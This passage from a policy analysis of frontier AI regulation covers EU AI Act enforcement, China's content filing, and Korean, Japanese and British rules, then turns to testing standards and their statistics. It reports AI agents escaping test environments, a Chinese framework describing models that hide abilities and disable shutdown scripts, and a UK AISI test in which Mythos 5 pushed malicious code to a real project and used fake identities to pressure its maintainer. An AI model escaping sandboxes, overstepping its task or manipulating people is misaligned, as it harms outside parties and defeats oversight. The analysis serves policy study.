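A company can comply with Article 55 without signing the Code. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that has not signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Unlike a signatory, which has committed to using outside evaluators unless an exemption applies, a non-signatory could argue that its in-house testing is good enough.

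Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard, creates a legal presumption that they comply. No such standard yet exists for these models.

### High-risk systems and assessment before sale

The Act's high-risk track covers AI used in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, along with AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity.

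In most cases, the provider assesses its own system. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. Even then, the provider can usually do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards. Delays to the standards would therefore create more work for notified bodies, which are in short supply.

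The assessment of AI in regulated products follows the rules for the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by an outside body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows it.

The regulation also makes the Commission responsible for assessing, before sale, systems that need a third-party assessment and that the AI Office supervises, often because the same company built both the system and the model inside it. A frontier developer might need the Commission to assess a face-recognition system based on its own model before selling that system. This is the closest the Act comes to government approval before release, although the assessment would apply to a specific product and not to the model.

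A conformity assessment of a hiring tool would examine whether the tool ranks applicants accurately and whether a person can overrule it, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2028, a small company will have to complete this assessment before it can lawfully sell a new hiring tool in the EU, while the developer of the much more powerful model inside the tool will need no comparable clearance.

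### Why the high-risk duties moved

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

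The official reason for the delay is that companies could not yet comply at a reasonable cost. The standards, guidance, national regulators and arrangements for approving outside assessors were all late. This is a good reason for some delay, since companies will find it hard to demonstrate compliance when nobody has agreed how to measure it. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start once the supporting standards and guidance were ready, and on the new dates at the latest. The final text fixed the dates, so a further delay would require another amendment.

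Lobbying also influenced the political deal that negotiators reached in May. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* links this special treatment to pressure from Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation.

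The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, and the warning is clearly right for frontier models. The amendment did not change Articles 51 and 55 or delay the Commission's enforcement powers. It also expanded the AI Office's authority over products that developers build on their own models. It did weaken the frontier rules slightly by removing the Commission's power to approve the Code and give it general validity across the EU. That power might have been a quick way to strengthen the Code's legal force.

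The delay for high-risk systems will have permanent effects. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay gives providers an extra 16 months, or 12 for regulated products, to bring systems under this exemption, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The postponement looks like a practical adjustment but also a partial retreat, particularly on machinery. A second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to explain as flexibility.

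Outside assessors (notified bodies) that already assess products under older EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That permission expires in late January 2028, even though the duties for those products don't begin until six months later. To continue, the assessors will need approval under the AI Act itself.

### What the Commission can do

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a developer's test documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect a violation. The developer must provide access to the model, which can include its source code.

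The Commission can then request measures from the developer under Article 93 of the AI Act. These include additional safeguards, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Although the Act calls these requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine. If a developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

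A clause in Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and legal representatives. The clause does not mention Article 55, which requires safety evaluations, so the Commission might have trouble using it to order a developer to run evaluations it had skipped. The Commission could still evaluate the model itself, restrict its sale or impose a fine.

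The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's side before fining it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

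### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the AI agents that broke out of tests in the summer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, cites people familiar with the matter who expect the investigations to open as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

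The European Commission prepared its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on October 9. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies replied on November 24. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments since.

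The timing of OpenAI's disclosure may also become an issue. According to BCLP, the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, but the agents' activity dated back to May. If the Act covers the incident, investigators will want to know when the company first realised that its models were involved.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

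Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to models before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, OpenAI had no duties under the Act for the unreleased model in the Hugging Face case.

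A Commission official told reporters that the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading would cover the Hugging Face case, but it is hard to find in the Act's text. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially for distribution or use, and a developer whose agent escapes is not supplying it to anyone.

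The Commission could instead point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real computers. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it does not describe an accidental escape well.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training ends. Both provisions would lose much of their effect if the Act did not apply before release. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

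The Commission may be able to avoid deciding whether the Act applied on the day the model escaped. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, so it would not cover tests on models already on sale. A developer that releases a model must also show that it assessed the risks properly, and investigators could ask whether that assessment took the escape into account.

Internal use raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not those of models with systemic risk. Supplying a system for a company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service. An American developer whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased frontier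 model might therefore already have duties under Article 55, while one that kept the model in San Francisco might not. The courts have not tested this reading, which rests partly on a recital.

### How close the EU is to a release condition

The company in the earlier example finishes training on March 1, gets an alarming biology result in mid-April and wants to release the model on May 15. If it has signed the Code, it can go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria. If those criteria rule out release without better safeguards, it has to wait until July or restrict the model. For an honest company with strict criteria, the Code would therefore be very close to a release condition.

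A company with looser criteria could find the same risk acceptable, explain its reasoning in the Model Report and release the model on schedule. The AI Office would receive the report around May 15 and might disagree. It could request more information, test the model, and eventually restrict it or order a recall, but customers would already have the model by then.

On the six-level scale, Article 55 therefore imposes a duty of own testing. For signatories, the Code goes most of the way to requiring independent evaluation, subject to the two exemptions. No official has to approve a release, and the Act does not specify a test result that would prevent one. EU rules still come closer to a release condition than any American law in force, because the Code ties the release decision to an assessment of acceptable risk and the Commission can remove a model it considers dangerous.

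How much the power to remove models deters developers depends on whether the Commission would use it against a leading American model. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and removing a popular model would anger European businesses that depend on it. The first investigations seem much more likely to end in a fine or a binding promise to improve test security than in removal.

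### Dates that could change the rules before 2032

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2027 | General-purpose models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 must comply |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems with listed uses |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products; the Commission reports on whether the AI Office has enough powers |
| August 1, 2029 | The Commission's power to change the compute threshold renews unless Parliament or the Council objects |
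| August 2, 2029 | The Commission reports on the whole Act and may propose amendments |
| August 2, 2031 | The Commission assesses enforcement, including whether the EU needs a separate agency |

The 2028 report matters most for frontier models, because in it the Commission must consider whether to strengthen the AI Office's enforcement powers. If the first investigations fail because of the research exemption, the Commission will have an obvious reason to propose amending it. The same debate could include a power to hold back a model while the AI Office examines it.

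Past EU legislation gives a rough idea of how long an amendment would take. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force more than three years later. At that pace, a major proposal following the 2029 review would not become law until late 2032, and its duties would probably start even later. But the Omnibus went from proposal to law in eight months because a deadline was approaching, so a narrow amendment after the 2028 report could be in force by 2030.

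Some changes could come without a new law. A harmonised standard for frontier models would replace the Code as the main way to show compliance, and it could make outside testing either more or less common. The Act also appears to let the Commission impose binding common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. If Anthropic or OpenAI challenges a fine, the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Act covers a model meant only for use inside the company.

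## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

Since 2023, China has barred developers from releasing AI services that could influence public opinion until officials have read the test results. In the EU, a developer can release a model before any official has read its results. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks themselves, and Japan asks companies to cooperate. The United Kingdom has one of the world's leading government testers but has never given it the power to require developers to hand over a model.

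### What a company must file in China before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including those that sell access to a model for use in other companies' software. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file the service with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide, lists even translation tools and coding assistants among the products this condition may cover.

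A company has to make a full filing if it built or fine-tuned the model or hosts it independently. If its app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, it only has to register the app locally. The law firm Fangda describes a second filing, for the algorithm, which the central CAC handles, while the provincial office handles the generative AI filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Systems that only a company's own staff use are generally exempt.

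The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, plus 955 registered apps and functions, though these figures count neither models nor companies (ABC Color, *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, 2026).

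The company tests its own service, or hires someone to do so, and submits a report with the filing. In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies that don't file risk enforcement. In 2025, the CAC ran a national campaign that targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of another campaign in 2026, but it doesn't break that number down by type of violation.

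### Thirty-one risks and a 90% pass rate

The tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

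The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke these failures and updates it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for automatic checking. The model passes if at least 90% of its answers in each check contain none of the 31 risks.

A second test measures refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. The latter set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refuses every political question would fail.

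The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be clean.

The 90% rule pools all risks into one score, which makes it a poor template for testing dangerous abilities. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 20 about trade secrets, of which about ten would turn up in a sample of 1,000. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point. Pooling may be tolerable for content moderation, where regulators care about how often a service goes wrong. It makes little sense for biological weapons, because one complete and correct set of instructions could do more harm than hundreds of rude answers.

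The tests check the content a service will produce for the public. Unlike the biology and cyber tests that American developers run, none of them measures what the model is capable of.

The standard is formally a recommended one, and the research centre CSET, which translated it, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts given how fast Chinese companies release models. Police inspections in 2026 give some support to that doubt. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Most operators had concentrated their security resources on preventing inappropriate answers, the failure a regulator can most easily see by typing questions into a chatbot.

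### Is this already approval before release?

China's rules for public AI services come very close to the sixth level of legal force. A company cannot lawfully launch a service until it has completed its filing, and that restriction is the defining feature of the level. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that most new public-facing models must pass a series of tests before release, and news reports sometimes call the system a licensing regime.

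Lists of countries with mandatory frontier testing usually leave out China, partly because the word "filing" suggests that a company merely notifies the regulator. A better reason to leave it out is that China's tests cover political content and data, so passing them provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

The duty also applies to services, not models, so a developer can train a model and use it internally for months, or offer it only abroad, without filing it. Qian examined more than 6,000 records in *China's AI Landscape* and found that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Under the national standard, companies should repeat their in-house assessment after an important update, but the public registry generally does not show that the update happened.

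Suppose the company in the earlier example wanted to launch in Beijing on May 15. With an average wait of two months, it would have to file in mid-March, a month before its biology tests produced the alarming result. The standard does not require those tests. Chinese officials could delay the launch if the chatbot mishandled questions about Taiwan, but they could also approve the model without knowing that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

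Forecasters asking whether any major country requires approval before an AI release should therefore specify which risks the approval must cover. The answer has been yes since 2023 if content risks count, but China's binding rules belong much closer to the bottom of the scale if only catastrophic risks count.

### Catastrophic risk in newer Chinese rules

Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk in increasing detail, so far mostly in non-binding documents. A 2024 framework published under the CAC's guidance raised the possibility that future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, came out in September 2026. It describes models that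 hide their abilities from evaluators, disable shutdown scripts, and break out of test environments into real systems, and it treats self-improving AI as a trend that has already begun.

The framework calls for developers to validate safety during training but does not give outside evaluators a legal right of access, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. It may still gain some force. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a ruler against which regulators can measure companies. China's content tests developed in a similar way. They began in a 2024 technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which became a national standard the following year.

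In China, the rule most likely to add a binding test is a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Standard, 2026) reports that officials have begun drafting it, and that Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. It would build on May 2026 guidelines that tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The country's planning agency also wants to speed up work on a general AI law.

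Progress may be slow. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers worry more about social and political instability, partly because they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far off. A state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That ranking predates the summer's break-ins and Framework 3.0, so it may be out of date.

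Voluntary practice is patchier in China than in the United States. Seventeen Chinese companies have endorsed a set of safety commitments, according to another issue of *AI Safety in China*. But only five of ten leading developers reported any safety evaluation results alongside a release over the past year, according to Concordia figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). If Beijing made such testing compulsory, the other five would have to start publishing results or show officials results they had kept private.

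In October, China's Ministry of Commerce also proposed requiring licences to export certain AI technologies. While it considers comments, companies must register such exports in advance (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)). The draft covers models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). As with the American export controls of June 2026, officials could restrict a model without testing it.

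### South Korea's duty to assess risks

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the European approach. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computing than a limit the government set by decree at 10^26 operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

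The Act requires the company to test its own model, which is the third level of legal force. It does not require an outside evaluator, and the company can release the model without waiting for the ministry's opinion. Like the AI Office in Europe, the ministry sees more than the public does, but it will see far fewer models than the AI Office because the Korean threshold is higher. The model in the earlier example, at 5 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU rules but not the Korean ones.

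Enforcement is light. If a developer skips its risk assessment, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the violation, and can fine it only for ignoring that order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year for fines, so the first could not come before late January 2027.

The fine is too small to matter to a company with billions in revenue. The order could matter more, because openly defying it would put a developer's relations with Korean business customers and the government at risk. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry.

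Like the EU, South Korea has a second set of rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as medicine and hiring. Providers should try to obtain certification in advance, but the Act does not require certification before sale. South Korea therefore does not require the kind of assessment that high-risk systems will need in the EU from December 2027.

### Japan's reliance on cooperation

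Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mostly encourages research and adoption. It created an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to draw up a national plan.

The Act mainly requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures. It sets no compute threshold, requires no test and contains no fines. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the companies guidance or advice. Japan also has an AI safety institute, which publishes guides to evaluation and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model), but developers don't have to use them. For frontier models, Japan therefore belongs in the top row of the scale, where developers have no duty to test.

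Japanese companies often follow non-binding official guidance because they deal with the same ministries repeatedly and care about their reputation. These incentives are weaker for the American and Chinese companies that develop most frontier models, because they have less at stake in Japan. A foreign developer under pressure to launch could ignore the guidance without breaking a specific rule. However, Japan can issue new guidance in months, and it has not committed itself to tests that might soon be obsolete.

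### The British tester without powers

UK AISI relies on agreements with developers because Parliament has never passed a law letting it compel access. The institute is a team within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023 while arguing that Britain should understand AI before regulating it.

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, the government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". In November 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence. Depending on the drafting, this could have put the United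 Kingdom at the fifth level, compulsory government access before release.

Ministers then postponed the bill. In early 2025 they were wary of diverging from the new Trump administration, and by the summer they were considering a wider AI bill that would also cover copyright, a much more contentious subject in Britain. Neither version has become law. The United Kingdom is therefore in the top row with Japan, although its government tests far more frontier models than most governments with stricter laws.

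The institute's lack of legal power has some advantages. Developers may share more with scientists who cannot fine them, and the institute can change its tests without waiting for legislation. But a developer can hand over a model late or not at all, and the public might never know. A legal power would be most useful when a company has something to hide, because goodwill is least reliable then.

Even a British law would have limited reach. Most frontier developers are based abroad, so the government would ultimately have to threaten their access to British customers or act against their British offices. Open models are easier to test, since anyone can download them without permission, but only after release. The institute tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Straits Times says the model got around the limits of the test environment in August 2026.

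| Country | Main instrument | Level for frontier models | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim Measures and national standard | Approval before release for public services, based on content and data; mostly guidance on catastrophic risk | A service that fails the content tests cannot launch |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Own testing above 10^26 operations | The ministry can order corrections |
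| Japan | AI Promotion Act | No duty | The government can give advice |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | No duty | The developer decides |

### Joint tests and mutual recognition

An international network of government testers grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

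The network's members test the same model and compare results. In the first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent facts, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. This work helps prepare for shared tests, but the first exercises used open models, so no developer had to trust ten governments with an unreleased one. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 were closer to what a pre-release law would need.

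The network also has no power to make its members accept each other's results. Under mutual recognition, a developer that had passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. The EU's AI Act allows a version of this for high-risk systems, letting assessors in a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU do the work of a notified body. No comparable arrangement exists for frontier models.

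A mutual recognition agreement would be hard to create. Two governments would need to test the same version of a model and agree on what counts as dangerous. They would also have to trust each other's testers, and some of the most important tests use classified information. A Japanese official could hardly rely on an American cyber test without seeing the questions. There is also nothing to recognise in countries without a compulsory test, which currently include the United Kingdom and the United States.

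A looser form of recognition is more realistic. A developer could attach a UK AISI report to the Model Report it sends to the EU's AI Office, and the office could treat it as evidence without being bound by it. This would save work without requiring a treaty.

### Evidence for and against convergence

Governments have copied thresholds more readily than testing arrangements. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. The order was repealed, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and South Korea's decree all use the same number. A shared threshold makes it easier for developers to work out where they have duties, but those duties can still differ greatly. For models above the threshold, Illinois requires a developer with high enough revenue to hire an auditor from 2028, while South Korea lets the developer do the whole assessment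 itself.

The laws have also converged somewhat in content. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks and found four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks, and taking steps to reduce them. The frameworks differed on which models and risks to cover and on whether outsiders should do testing. California legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to use outside assessors, then removed the requirement before the final vote. Michigan's pending bill would require outside assessors, while a Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they had used them.

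But CSIS's comparison covered six American state bills, the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and left out the Chinese, Korean and Japanese laws. The agreement it found is therefore strong evidence that Western legislators and the companies that lobby them are converging, but weak evidence of a global consensus. Japan's law requires none of the four measures, so including it would break the pattern.

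Companies can spread a strict rule to other countries by following it everywhere. Frontier models are expensive to train, and developers usually sell much the same version in many countries. If a company hires outside evaluators to comply with the EU's code before a worldwide release, customers in Tokyo and London benefit as well. Rules spread this way most easily when they require tests and documents, since repeating those for each country would only add cost. Rules that delay a release spread less easily, because the company can launch outside the EU first.

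China's filing system has encouraged companies to offer separate versions of their products in China. To offer its AI features there, Apple arranged for Alibaba's Qwen models to provide some of them. Apple's service completed registration on July 8, 2026, according to Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*. Apple had no reason to apply Chinese content rules to users in California. A test that reflects one government's political priorities is unlikely to become the default worldwide, even if that government enforces it strictly.

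Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026) describes a similar institutional pattern in China and the United States, where both governments want to examine powerful models before public release. The timing is similar, but CAISI's agreements are voluntary and concern national security, while China's filing is compulsory and mostly concerns content. The two systems would be much more alike if China's mandatory standard for agents included tests for escape or cyberattack.

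Diplomacy has not yet produced a shared test either. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow development. China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July. The incident channel is probably more useful for testing than the forum, because each government could learn what kind of failure the other had found without handing over a model or accepting the other's verdict on it.

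## Technical standards and the reliability of test results

Governments can accept each other's test results only if they agree on what a test involves, and most frontier AI laws don't specify this even for their own jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Neither phrase specifies how many times to run a test or what counts as a bad result. China's content standard sets a sample of 1,000 questions and a 90% pass mark, but it does not cover dangerous abilities.

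### How a legal phrase becomes a test

Legislators often use vague phrases deliberately, because technical details in a statute are hard to change, and they expect a standards body to supply them. European toy law, for example, says that toys for children under three must not have parts small enough to swallow or inhale. CEN, one of Europe's standards bodies, turned this into a test that a part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. A manufacturer can check a part in seconds and keep a record as proof of compliance, and an inspector who doubts the record can repeat the test.

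Frontier models have no agreed equivalent. The biology tests in the earlier example compared people working with and without the model. A legal test based on that comparison would have to specify how many people take part, how long they get, whether the model's safeguards are on, and how large a difference between the groups is too large.

Until a standards body answers such questions, the company decides first. A regulator may disagree, and a court may settle the matter, probably years after the release. Lawyers on both sides would then cite what other developers do. If every large developer spent two days on biology tests, a company that did the same could plausibly say it had followed the industry consensus, even if two days was far too short.

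### The late European standards

CEN and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC, are writing the AI Act's standards in a joint committee. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. In October 2025, the two organisations adopted emergency measures to make the main standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the deadline. A small group would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its public consultation could skip the usual final vote. The first draft, on quality management, went out for consultation only that October.

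A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has checked the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Delays in this process were a main reason why the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

For frontier models, the contents of the Commission's request matter more than the delay. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but not for a way to test whether a general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack. Even if the committee had finished on time, developers of frontier models would still have to rely on the Code of Practice. If the Commission requested a standard for these models in early 2027, and drafting took as long as the revised schedule for high-risk systems allows, the standard would arrive in mid-2030.

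### What ISO, NIST and the companies have written

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard covers how the company makes decisions and includes no test of a model's abilities, so a developer could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model.

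In the United States, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and a draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models in 2024. In January 2026, CAISI published draft practices for automated testing of language models. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without being told to. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, these practices are mainly for people who train and evaluate advanced agents. A shared definition would make incident reports from different companies easier to compare, but it would not set an acceptable number of incidents.

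The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous abilities. These reports are probably the closest thing to a written industry consensus. The Forum's members know the most about this testing, but a law that refers to industry practice lets them help define their own legal duty.

| Source | What exists | What is missing for frontier models |
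|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards in preparation for high-risk systems | A standard for models with systemic risk |
| ISO and IEC | A certifiable standard for managing AI | Tests of dangerous abilities |
| NIST and CAISI | Voluntary frameworks and guidance on testing | Public pass marks for dangerous abilities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on members' methods | Independence from the developers |

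Rules for outside assessors are at an equally early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" to show readers how much an assessor was able to check. They place the best current practice at the first level and do not think the top two are feasible yet. At the fourth, an assessor could rule out significant deception by the company.

### What a clean test can rule out

Even with a perfect standard, the number of trials would limit what a test could show. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they see none, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is very nearly 3/n for large n.

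If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out only failure rates above 1%. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail in 0.9% of them, or 9,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Running 3 million trials may be practical for a chatbot that answers in seconds. If each trial is a five-hour task for an agent, the trials would take 15 million hours in total, or about 1,700 years. A developer could finish in about two months by running 10,000 copies of the model at once, but people would still have to build enough varied tasks and check the results.

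A company that can repeat a test can get a clean result by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the company tries 20 slightly different but equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Counting only the final test would reward repeated attempts, so a standard should require developers to report every attempt.

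The 3/n rule also requires independent trials that resemble real use. Testers learn little about cyberattacks from three hundred versions of one biology question, and trials that influence each other provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Both problems arose in a British government test in July 2026.

### The test that reached a real software project

Between July 25 and 28, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven frontier models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To measure the agents' full abilities, the institute gave them internet access and tested them without their cyber safeguards.

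In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. Investigators found no resulting harm.

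Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK AISI cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. If those runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. At a rate of 21%, testers who did only ten runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

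The other six models had 79 runs between them, an average of about 13 each. Thirteen clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 20%, which is close to the rate that Mythos 5 showed. A clean record in this test is therefore weak evidence that another model was safer. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left account credentials online that agents in later runs found and used.

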